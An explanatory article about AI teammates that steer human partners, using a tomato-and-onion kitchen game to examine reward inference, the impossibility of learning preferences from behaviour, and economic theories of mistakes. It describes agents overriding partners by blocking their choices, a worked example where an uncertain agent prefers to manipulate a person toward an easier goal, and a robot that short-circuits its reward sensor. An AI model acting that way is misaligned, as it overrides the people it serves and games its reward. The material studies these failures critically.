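# When an AI teammate mistakes a partner's different goals for poor play

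## What steering a partner means and why partners depart from the best play

Human–AI teaming is the study of people and AI agents working on a task together. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as moving a character in a video game or a robot arm in a workshop. Most work in the field aims to build agents that adapt to whatever their human partner does. Some researchers have built agents that also try to change what the partner does so that the team scores higher. The designer defines that score in advance, and the agent uses it as its standard for better play. A partner whose actions lower the score may be making a mistake, but they may also want something the score leaves out or know something the designer did not.

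### Adapting and steering

Much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a test of coordination. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. At every time step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with the tile in front, for example to pick up an onion or put one in a pot.

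A state is the positions of the cooks and objects at one moment. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The task reward is the score the designer gives the agent to maximise, which here is the points for served soups. In training, the agent plays a very large number of games and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The partner, the human who shares the task, also has a policy, but the agent can only infer it from what the partner does.

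An agent adapts when it predicts its partner's actions and chooses its own to suit them. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in which the person stands near a finished soup and the agent stands at a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the team would do best if the person added the onion and the agent delivered the soup, but the person is evidently about to fetch a plate. An agent that expects the best play goes to its own plates too, so both cooks do the same job. An adapting agent would leave the soup to the person and add the onion. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an adaptive method that groups recorded play into types of strategy, checks which type best predicts the current partner's moves, and selects a response learned for that type. The paper notes that people have their own preferences and often play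 poorly. The method does not have to determine which of these explains a given move, since it responds to the behaviour either way.

Steering a partner means acting to change what the partner does, by moving objects, blocking, suggesting or taking over part of the control. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this in the kitchen game. One agent learned to set a plate down beside the person, who then dropped an onion and plated the soup. Another stood in front of the onions until the person turned to the tomatoes. In the tomato tasks, the researchers had doubled the agent's reward for an all-tomato soup. People who played by the standard rule, which rewards both soups equally, then counted as suboptimal, although their play had not changed.

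A newer method also depends on the score. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) build a pool of simulated teams and rate each one's quality from 0 to 1 based on its score. A second program estimates how closely the current game resembles each team in the pool. The average of the ratings, weighted by resemblance, gives a running estimate of how good the current play is. During training, the agent earns a bonus whenever this estimate rises over the next few steps. The bonus includes no term for what the partner wants. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the pool may not contain the forms of cooperation that people would prefer, in which case steering cannot recover them.

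In *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2021) directly compared adapting to a partner with steering one. In their maze game, a person and an agent must close in on one of two fleeing targets from both sides, and the person can't easily see which target is better. Their supportive agent treats the person's choice of target as unaffected by its own moves. Their explicit guidance agent points out the best target, and their implicit guidance agent moves so that the person can work out which target it is heading for. Among 97 participants, both kinds of guidance led to the best target more often than support did, and people felt more in charge under implicit guidance than under explicit guidance. The game gave participants no evident reason to want the worse target, so the guidance had only planning errors to correct, which an agent can't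 assume outside such a game.

### Seven reasons to fetch tomatoes

In an invented example, a kitchen serves onion soup and tomato soup, each worth 20 points. Onion soup takes one minute to make and tomato soup takes two. In a ten-minute round, the partner could earn 200 points by serving ten onion soups or 100 by serving five tomato soups, but the partner keeps fetching tomatoes.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed a similar example in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. In their kitchen, onion and tomato soup are each worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better choice. Yu, Gao and colleagues point out that a person may reasonably dislike onions and cook only tomatoes.

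A departure here means any partner action that differs from the best action under the task reward, whatever its cause. Each use of a tomato in the invented kitchen is a departure. Departures have at least seven possible causes.

| Cause | What is going on | An error by the partner's own objective? | A fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The partner meant to take an onion and pressed the wrong key | Yes | Wait, or help undo it |
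| False belief | The partner thinks tomato soup pays 60 points | Yes | State the price |
| Short-sighted planning | The tomatoes are nearer, and the partner overlooks the longer cooking | Yes | Point out the total time, or steer towards onions |
| Liking | The partner enjoys making tomato soup | No | Help with the tomato soup |
| Side goal | The partner is practising the tomato recipe | No | Leave the tomatoes to the partner and cook onions in another pot |
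| Unmodelled constraint | The partner cannot reach the onions, and the agent's map does not show this | No | Carry onions over |
| Knowledge the agent lacks | The partner has heard that the onions are spoiled | No | Follow the partner, or ask |

The partner's objective is what the person is trying to achieve, including preferences and side goals that the task reward leaves out. The last row is a special case because, if the onions really are spoiled, tomato soup is the best play even for the score. The move then looks like a departure only because the agent is wrong about the best play.

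Under all seven causes, the partner starts by taking a tomato from the crate and carrying it to the pot. Repetition soon rules out a slip, because if one fetch in twenty goes wrong by accident, the chance of three accidents in a row is 1 in 8,000. Under the other six causes, the partner fetches tomatoes every time. Some of these causes can be told apart later, for instance when the first tomato soup earns 20 points and a partner with a false belief about its value sees the true figure. An agent that steers early may lose this evidence, because if it blocks the tomato crate, a partner who was wrong about the soup's value and a partner who likes tomatoes may both switch to onions.

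A wrong response can also do more harm than no response. Blocking the tomatoes leaves a partner who cannot reach the onions with nothing to cook. Telling the price to someone who is practising a recipe is harmless but useless. Partners with different goals also appear in real data. When Hong and colleagues recorded pairs of people for training, they gave one person in some pairs a small extra reward for moving ingredients to the counters and did not tell the other. The uninformed players could not predict their partners' actions, and coordination suffered.

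### Noisy rationality

To infer anything from a partner's moves, an agent needs an assumption about how people choose. The most common one is noisy rationality, which the technical literature usually calls Boltzmann rationality. It holds that people choose better actions more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in the action's value:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

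The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how closely behaviour follows value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choices are random when β = 0 and become optimal as β grows without limit. The model has theoretical support, for example as a description of agents who must spend effort to find out which option is best, but the paper argues that inferring what people value will require richer models.

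In the tomato kitchen, onion soup has a value of 2 and tomato soup a value of 1, measured in tens of points per minute. With these two options, the formula gives a 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β)) chance of choosing tomatoes.

| β | Chance of choosing tomatoes once | Chance of four times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 16 |
| 1 | 27% | about 1 in 190 |
| 3 | 5% | about 1 in 200,000 |

Suppose the agent holds these values fixed and adjusts only β. After four tomatoes in a row, the best fit is β = 0, so the agent concludes that the partner chooses at random, even though the partner has made the same choice every time.

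Now suppose the partner thinks that tomato soup earns 60 points. To this partner its value is 3, and with β = 3 the chance of choosing tomatoes is 95%, or 82% for four in a row. A second partner knows how many points the soup really earns but enjoys making it as much as an extra 40 points. Its value to this partner is also 3, so the probabilities are the same. As long as neither partner learns anything new, the agent can't tell them apart by watching them fetch tomatoes, but only the first would welcome a correction. An impossibility theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour extends this point well beyond this kitchen example.

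The table above assumes that the reward and β are fixed, so the model can account for a departure from the best play only as noise. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard way of training language models on human judgements for the same reason, because a fixed β treats deviations as uniform random noise and leaves no place for systematic bias. They lower β for individual judgements that a language model flags as probably biased, which reduces the weight of those judgements in training. They tested this on questions designed to provoke known biases, where one answer was identifiably less biased than the other. The tomato kitchen has no such answer to check against. Lowering β there would make the agent learn less from the tomatoes without explaining why the partner fetched them.

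Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that noisy rationality can fail to learn from a person's repeated choices. For example, a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work takes A four days in a row, though B is the shortest. If the agent already has a fixed reward for each route, noisy rationality still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones. On recordings of people playing the kitchen game, noisy rationality predicted their next moves no better than random guessing.

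Laidlaw and Dragan propose that people choose a whole policy noisily and then stick to it. Their model learns from the first four days and predicts route A for the fifth. This clearly improves prediction, but the reward stays fixed, so route A still counts as suboptimal. The model would make the same prediction whether or not the commuter was stopping at a bakery on the way. An agent with this model could predict every tomato its partner uses and still classify each one as an error.

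### Two faults in the agent's model

An agent can be wrong about the tomatoes for two reasons. The task reward may omit something the person cares about, such as a preference or a side goal. Or the agent may have a wrong model of how the person decides, and so miss that the person has a false belief or plans only a short way ahead. Researchers call both problems misspecification, and in both cases the agent sees the same gap between the play it expected and the play it observed.

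The two faults tend to cause opposite errors. An agent whose reward omits a liking for tomatoes takes that preference for a mistake, while an agent with a wrong model of the person's decisions may take a mistake for a preference. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the second error in a simple grid world with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. An agent that assumes noisy rationality infers that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one, which may be false. In that paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of decision-making damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β to simulated biased people is useful but cannot always capture a systematic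 bias.

Yu and colleagues trained their agent with simulated partners who pursue hidden rewards, such as a reward for handling tomatoes. They prove that a suitable hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing. This helps an agent that only needs to adapt, because it meets a wide range of habits in training. But it also means that a partner's mistake can look like a different goal, so a partner who has misread the price may seem to love tomatoes. The agent itself still pursues the task reward and does not try to satisfy its partners' hidden rewards.

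The unmodelled constraint and the missing knowledge fit neither description exactly. In both cases the agent is wrong about the kitchen, because its model includes an option the partner does not have or lacks a fact the partner knows. As with an incomplete reward, a sensible action then looks like a poor one.

### False and missed corrections

These faults lead the agent to make two kinds of error. A false correction is steering a partner away from an action that serves the partner's own objective, as when the agent blocks someone who likes making tomato soup from using tomatoes. A missed correction is failing to steer a partner away from an action that is an error by the partner's own objective, as when the agent silently helps someone who mistakenly believes that tomato soup is worth 60 points. An agent that never steers makes no false corrections but misses every real error, while one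 that treats every departure from the best play as an error misses none but also corrects partners who are successfully pursuing other goals.

The task reward reflects only one of these harms. If the partner has misread the price and the agent does nothing, the partner's soups earn 100 points in ten minutes when 200 were possible, and the total shows the loss. If the partner likes tomatoes and the agent forces a switch to onions, the total rises by the same 100 points, so the false correction looks like a success. Yu and colleagues recognised this problem in their own evaluation and treated human players' opinions as the more fundamental measure, because a partner with strong preferences may play in a way that scores poorly. Hong and colleagues warn that influence under the wrong objective can hinder the people it is meant to help, and they regard giving the agent proper uncertainty as a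 crucial next step.

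## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

An agent that is unsure what its partner wants cannot always find out by watching for longer. In the tomato kitchen, this fails if the partner never learns the true price. More generally, several proofs in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, show that no amount of watching is enough without some assumption about how people make mistakes.

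### Why unlimited data would not be enough

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed what he called the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Real systems have far less data and computing power, yet Christiano considered even this version far from solved.

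A machine can imitate the person perfectly, errors included, by following the table. To do better than the person, it must discard some entries, and it needs a model of human error to identify which ones. Researchers usually choose between models by comparing how well they predict, but that doesn't help here because the table already predicts everything the person does. This is why Christiano regarded the error model as the main part of the problem.

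By the same argument, the table is enough for an agent that only adapts to its partner, but an agent that steers must also know whether fetching a tomato was a mistake, which the table does not show. Asking the partner does not solve this, because the table already includes everything the partner would say in reply. An answer such as "tomato soup is better" could express a taste or a false belief about the price, so the agent also needs a model of how people answer questions.

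The error models in use in 2015 were simple, such as random noise in the observations or noisy rationality. Christiano doubted that a full description of human error would be easier to write than a full description of human behaviour. He made an exception for narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Driving from one place to another may qualify, but designing a city probably does not. The kitchen game looks narrow as long as the partner cares only about soup, but a partner who is practising a recipe has a goal from outside the game.

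### Any reward can fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the problem. Its environment has states, actions and rules for how actions change the state, but no score. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A policy π picks one action in each state. The planner p is the process, rational or not, that turns the person's reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π. It contains all of the person's skill and biases.

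The observing agent knows the policy π and the environment completely, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. Its task is to split π into a planner p and a reward R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy, which proves the theorem. A partner who always fetches tomatoes may therefore want tomatoes and plan well, or want onions and have a planner that sends them to the tomato crate regardless. The theorem also covers the reverse case, in which the planner is fixed and the reward varies, much as in Yu and colleagues' proof about hidden rewards.

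Some ambiguity in inferred rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the order of a person's preferences unchanged. Other ambiguities can be removed by watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that neither fact solves the problem when the planner, meaning the way a person turns goals into actions, is unknown, because the person may err in every environment.

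They then construct three pairs that fit any policy whatever. They call these pairs degenerate, because each fits the behaviour without explaining it.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a steering agent would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to the partner, so steering does neither good nor harm |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Every move is right, so never steer |
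| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Every move is wrong, so always steer |

All three predict the partner's next move perfectly, although they give a steering agent contradictory advice.

### The cost of not knowing the reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents with faulty reward readings. One example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward it obtains and the most it could have obtained. They prove that if every kind of fault is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to people by treating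 human behaviour as the faulty reading.

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between onions and tomatoes. One ingredient is worth 1 point each time and the other is worth nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. If it chooses onions n times, its regret is 10 − n when onions are the valuable ingredient and n when tomatoes are. The two regrets add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below 5, which is half the largest possible regret.

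This bound describes the worst case. An agent with good reason to think onions are the more likely answer would expect to do better, but it could not get that reason from the behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, since a reading that may be faulty in any way has no real connection to the true reward. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper (2018) thought that the version about human preferences added little to it, and that the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

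### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs, though they look contrived, are among the simplest explanations available. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. If they are right, scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the degenerate pairs.

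Suppose the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the person's behaviour has a program a million bits long. Running its planner on its reward produces the person's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into a degenerate pair, such as one whose planner outputs the policy whatever the reward is. If the instructions for both steps take 100 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. A preference for short programs therefore cannot rule out the degenerate pairs.

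A similar construction reverses the partner's preferences. A partner who wants tomatoes and plans well would act identically to one who wants to avoid tomatoes but whose planner flips the sign of every reward before using it. The program describing the second partner is longer only by the instructions for two reversals, so simplicity barely distinguishes a set of preferences from its opposite.

An obvious objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs an enormous one. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann respond by restricting the claim to reasonable languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both,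 have short programs. They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. The NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted draft objected that if the constant is large, a huge number of pairs count as "among the simplest", so membership of that group means little.

Other measures of simplicity do not remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair still does well when the measure also counts running time. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, they must also assume that a planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity would favour the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

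The argument also requires the pair that people would call reasonable to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Otherwise, choosing the simplest pair might still yield the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this greater complexity only as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes.

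| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner | Theorem |
| The three degenerate pairs fit every policy | Theorem |
| Worst-case regret is at least half the maximum | Theorem, if every reward function is possible |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" languages, a term without a settled definition |
| Reversing both planner and reward adds little complexity | Proved under the same condition |
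| The reasonable pair is clearly more complex | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The reasons given for it show that a reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people do act by planning towards a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour might work that way too, and the reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

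Even then, the reversed pair would be only a few bits longer. Under the usual rule that each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, three extra bits make the shorter explanation 8 times as likely. Further observation would never change that ratio, but describing the explanations in a different language could reverse it.

### What counts as overriding a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann also use planner-reward pairs to define when an agent overrides a person's preferences. A person's policy covers every situation, including those in which someone has manipulated or coerced them. Given a pair (p, R) compatible with that policy, an agent overrides the person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their policy leads to high regret for R. Regret is how far the result falls short of the best one the agent could have brought about by acting differently.

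Suppose the agent in the ten-minute kitchen round can either block the tomatoes or leave the partner alone. If the partner enjoys tomato soup enough to value each one at 60 points, five tomato soups are worth 300 points to them and ten onion soups are worth 200. Blocking then overrides the partner's preferences and has a regret of 100. If the partner cares only about points and has misread how many a tomato soup earns, five tomato soups are worth 100. Blocking then has no regret, and leaving the partner alone has a regret of 100.

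Under this definition, an agent that does nothing overrides a mistaken partner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, saying that the definition has no natural default, so an agent that fails to make a person fully rational also counts as overriding them. They concede that it does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. The definition covers both false and missed corrections, but an agent can apply it only after settling on R, which behaviour alone does not determine.

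They also show how slight uncertainty about R can make manipulation attractive. Suppose an agent could change a person so that they pursue some easy goal instead. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that whatever the person pursues after the change is what they truly wanted. In an invented example, leaving the person alone is worth 10, while changing them is worth 200 if the new goal counts and 9 if only the old one does. The expected value of the change is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the agent prefers to change the person.

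### A price list as a test

The question is easier to answer if the agent considers only two explanations for the tomatoes: the partner is mistaken about prices, or the partner likes tomatoes. Suppose the agent gives these probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, based on earlier experience, and the partner would choose tomatoes 90% of the time under either explanation.

The agent now sees ten tomato choices in a row. Under both explanations, this sequence has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the sequence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Since it multiplies both priors by the same number, the probabilities remain 0.8 and 0.2, and a thousand more such observations would not change them.

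Then the partner reads a correct price list. A partner who had been mistaken about prices would now choose tomatoes with a probability of only 0.1, while one who likes them would still do so with a probability of 0.9. The partner takes another tomato:

P(mistaken) = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31

This single choice lowers the probability of error from 0.8 to about 0.31, and a second tomato would lower it to about 0.05. If the partner had switched to onions after reading the list, the probability would have risen to about 0.97.

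The test works only if the partner believes the list. A mistaken partner who distrusts it keeps choosing tomatoes 90% of the time, just like a partner who enjoys them. The table shows how the result depends on the chance that a mistaken partner distrusts the list.

| Chance of distrust | Probability that a mistaken partner takes the next tomato | P(mistaken) after one tomato | P(mistaken) after very many |
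|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.31 | close to 0 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the agent distrusts its partner at all, the probability of error eventually stops falling, however long the agent watches. An agent that wrongly trusts its partner completely will soon conclude that the partner likes tomatoes and leave a real mistake uncorrected.

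The test also addresses only one kind of mistake. A partner who overlooks the longer cooking time would keep choosing tomatoes after reading the prices, and so would one who cannot reach the onions. If the agent doesn't consider these explanations, it will conclude that all such partners prefer tomatoes.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand with the same structure. Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. She calls, so she stays in and the two compare hands. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has that pair. These opposite motives lead to the same call. In practice, they note, one could tell the motives apart by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, much as the price list fixes what the partner knows. But anyone who reads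 her behaviour this way already assumes a great deal about how people turn beliefs into actions. The price-list test likewise assumes only two possible partners and specifies in advance how each chooses.

### What the positive results assume

Many recent results avoid the impossibility theorem by assuming more about the planner, often that the person is noisily rational, with a known model of the environment and a known weight on future rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem for this case. Even with unlimited data, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, a number for each state that one can add to the reward when the person enters that state and subtract when they leave. For example, an alternative reward might give the partner 5 extra points for picking up an ingredient and take away 5 when they put it down. Apart from a correction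 for delay, the points cancel, so both rewards lead to the same play.

This ambiguity matters when the environment changes. If ingredients sometimes slip from the cook's hands, the partner can collect the 5 points without later losing them, and the two rewards no longer lead to the same play. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two remedies. One is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is known, such as 0 for standing still. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions for a new environment. The other is to watch the same person in two environments with sufficiently different rules, which determines the reward up to a constant.

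These remedies also need an assumption about what the person believes. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, Rawat and Rust count 10 free numbers in a policy, while beliefs about where each action leads can involve 200. Economists often assume rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Others assume that the reward is known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the server's only reward and inferred the players' beliefs about their chances from their choice of serve direction.

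In the tomato kitchen, an agent that assumes its partner's beliefs are accurate must conclude that the partner likes tomatoes, while an agent that assumes the partner cares only about points must conclude from the same evidence that the partner has a false belief.

A partner in a team also responds to what the agent does. The exact reward can be impossible to recover from a single fixed pair of policies, so *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that approximately preserves one player's best responses to the other. Such a reward could help an agent predict how a partner will react to steering, but it would not show whether the partner welcomes it.

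*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption about the planner. It requires only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward. The feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies this limit.

Suppose that onion soup is worth 20 points to the partner and tomato soup an unknown x. In one round, the partner makes five tomato soups, worth 5x, when it could have made ten onion soups, worth 200. If the agent assumes that the partner loses at most 20 points per round, then 200 − 5x is at most 20, so x is at least 36 and the partner must value tomato soup at more than its price. Raising the assumed limit to 100 points allows x to be as low as 20, which leaves open the possibility that the partner is simply wrong about the price.

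With several people, the method keeps only the rewards that are consistent with every person's limit. If a second cook makes only onion soup and has the same limit of 20 points, x is at most 44. Combining the two cooks' limits puts x between 36 and 44, but only if they share a reward. If one likes tomatoes and the other doesn't, the combined range may describe neither of them.

Kim and colleagues prove that more data can shrink the set of candidate rewards but never enlarge it, provided that the stated limits do not exclude the true reward. If the people observed vary enough, the set can come close to the correct one even if none of them is near-optimal. They tested this in a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. They measured how much lower the truly best route scored under the inferred reward than the highest-scoring route. This error fell from 0.389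 with one person to 0.043 with twenty, while the error of a comparison method based on noisy rationality fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

All the simulated people in that test had the same goal and differed only in what they knew. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance. When a partner's objective is uncertain, there is no obvious standard for judging performance, because the score may not measure what the partner cares about.

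An agent does not always need to reduce the feasible set to a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across that set. That loss also measures how uninformative the evidence is for the decision.

If the agent knows that tomato soup is worth between 36 and 60 points to the partner, it should leave the partner alone, because doing so can lose at most 20 points in a round, while blocking the tomatoes can lose 100. If the range is 20 to 60, either choice can lose 100. In such cases, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

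## Arguments about when a choice is a mistake

An agent cannot tell whether fetching tomatoes is an error just by watching its partner, so if it steers the partner, it needs another standard of error. The score provides one based on what the designer wanted. Economists have looked for standards based on what the person choosing wants, because a government that hopes to improve people's choices faces much the same problem as the agent.

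### Revealed preference

Economists have traditionally assumed that people choose rationally and inferred what is good for them from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If Joe takes cake when he could have had fruit, then cake is better for him. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two readings of this. In the first, Joe has objectives and his choices reveal them. In the second, "better for Joe" just means "what Joe would choose", so economists don't need to know his reasons. Neither reading allows for mistakes, so a partner who fetches tomatoes is taken to prefer tomatoes even if they have misread the price.

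The approach is hard to apply when choices conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and stated the prices at which they would sell it back, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with a mug or with the same sums, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Such choices look irrational taken together, but the conflict does not show which one is wrong, since the sellers may have valued the mug too highly or the choosers may have valued it too little.

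Even rational choices don't fully show what makes a person better off. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a person who always shares with others when possible. Sharing may make this person happy, or they may share only to avoid guilt, in which case they would be happier without the option. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* develops this problem by noting that people may enjoy deciding for themselves or find it a burden, so an outcome may be worth more or less to them when someone else picks it. A partner might happily switch to onions but resent finding the tomato crate blocked, and their earlier choices would not show how much they resent it.

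### Three ways to identify a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel keep choice as the standard but rely on it only where it is consistent. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never pick y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. These conditions are features, such as the time of day or the order of display, that may affect a choice but do not count as part of the options. If Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, he does not unambiguously choose either one, and Bernheim and Rangel treat both as acceptable.

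They prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, which any usable ranking must avoid. Suppose Joe seems to choose cake over fruit, fruit over yoghurt and yoghurt over cake. Offered all three, he has to take one. If he takes cake, he does so while yoghurt is available, so he does not unambiguously choose yoghurt over cake. Taking fruit or yoghurt would rule out one of the other two comparisons in the same way.

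Bernheim and Rangel set a choice aside as suspect if the person was wrong about the available options or their consequences, perhaps through inattention or poor memory. They count a suspect choice as a mistake if it conflicts with the same person's choices in situations that are not suspect. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that the traffic comes from the right. The visitor's choices when paying attention show what they wanted.

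Under this definition, whether a choice is a mistake depends on what information was available to the person. A partner who overlooks a price list on the kitchen wall makes a mistake, but one who had no way to learn the price does not, although they would presumably still like to know it.

Joe also cannot always settle the matter by saying which of his choices should count. Suppose he resolves in the morning to eat fruit, then takes cake at noon. He makes any advance ruling, like the resolution, before he faces the cake. Bernheim and Rangel regard such a ruling as one more choice, with no special authority over the others.

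In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin try to recover information from mistaken choices instead of discarding them. They first use bets to find out what a person believes, then compare those beliefs with the facts, and then look for a theory of the error that also explains the person's other choices.

Their 2007 paper gives an example with a fair coin. After three heads in a row, a woman prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The first bet is worth $102.50 on average and the second $105. After three tails she makes the opposite error, and with no earlier flips she picks the better bet. The simplest explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

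If we know that she wrongly expects tails after three heads, we can infer what she likes from her other choices. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she must like oranges more. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that anyone understands human thinking well enough to reinterpret most mistaken choices in this way.

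An agent in the tomato kitchen could offer its partner a small prize for correctly guessing how many points the next tomato soup will earn. If the partner wants the prize, a guess of 60 would reveal the false belief, and a guess of 20 would suggest that the partner doesn't hold it. Bets work best for beliefs about checkable facts. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that other cases are less clear. For example, people who move to a richer neighbourhood and become less happy may have failed to foresee their envy, or they may have foreseen it and refused to let it guide them.

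A third standard comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge steers people without removing any options, for example by making one option the default. Its purpose is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Setting down a plate beside a partner could count as a nudge, but blocking the tomato crate could not, because it removes an option.

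Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, sorts people who are nudged into three groups. Some already know what they want, like a heart patient who is glad to get text reminders to take his medicine. Others have a self-control problem and welcome help, like a smoker who wants to quit. The rest form their preference because of the nudge. For example, an employee prefers whichever health plan is her default, cheap or expensive. She is content either way, so her employer cannot use her judgement to decide which default to set. Sunstein concedes that this choice requires some direct assessment of her welfare.

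Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, accepts the test for the first two groups but doubts that the second is large. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, 70 percent said they did. Sugden objects that this is a very low bar and that the question opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people restrict themselves when they can. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, about 3,000 a week, or roughly one in 900, used a button that locked them out of their accounts.

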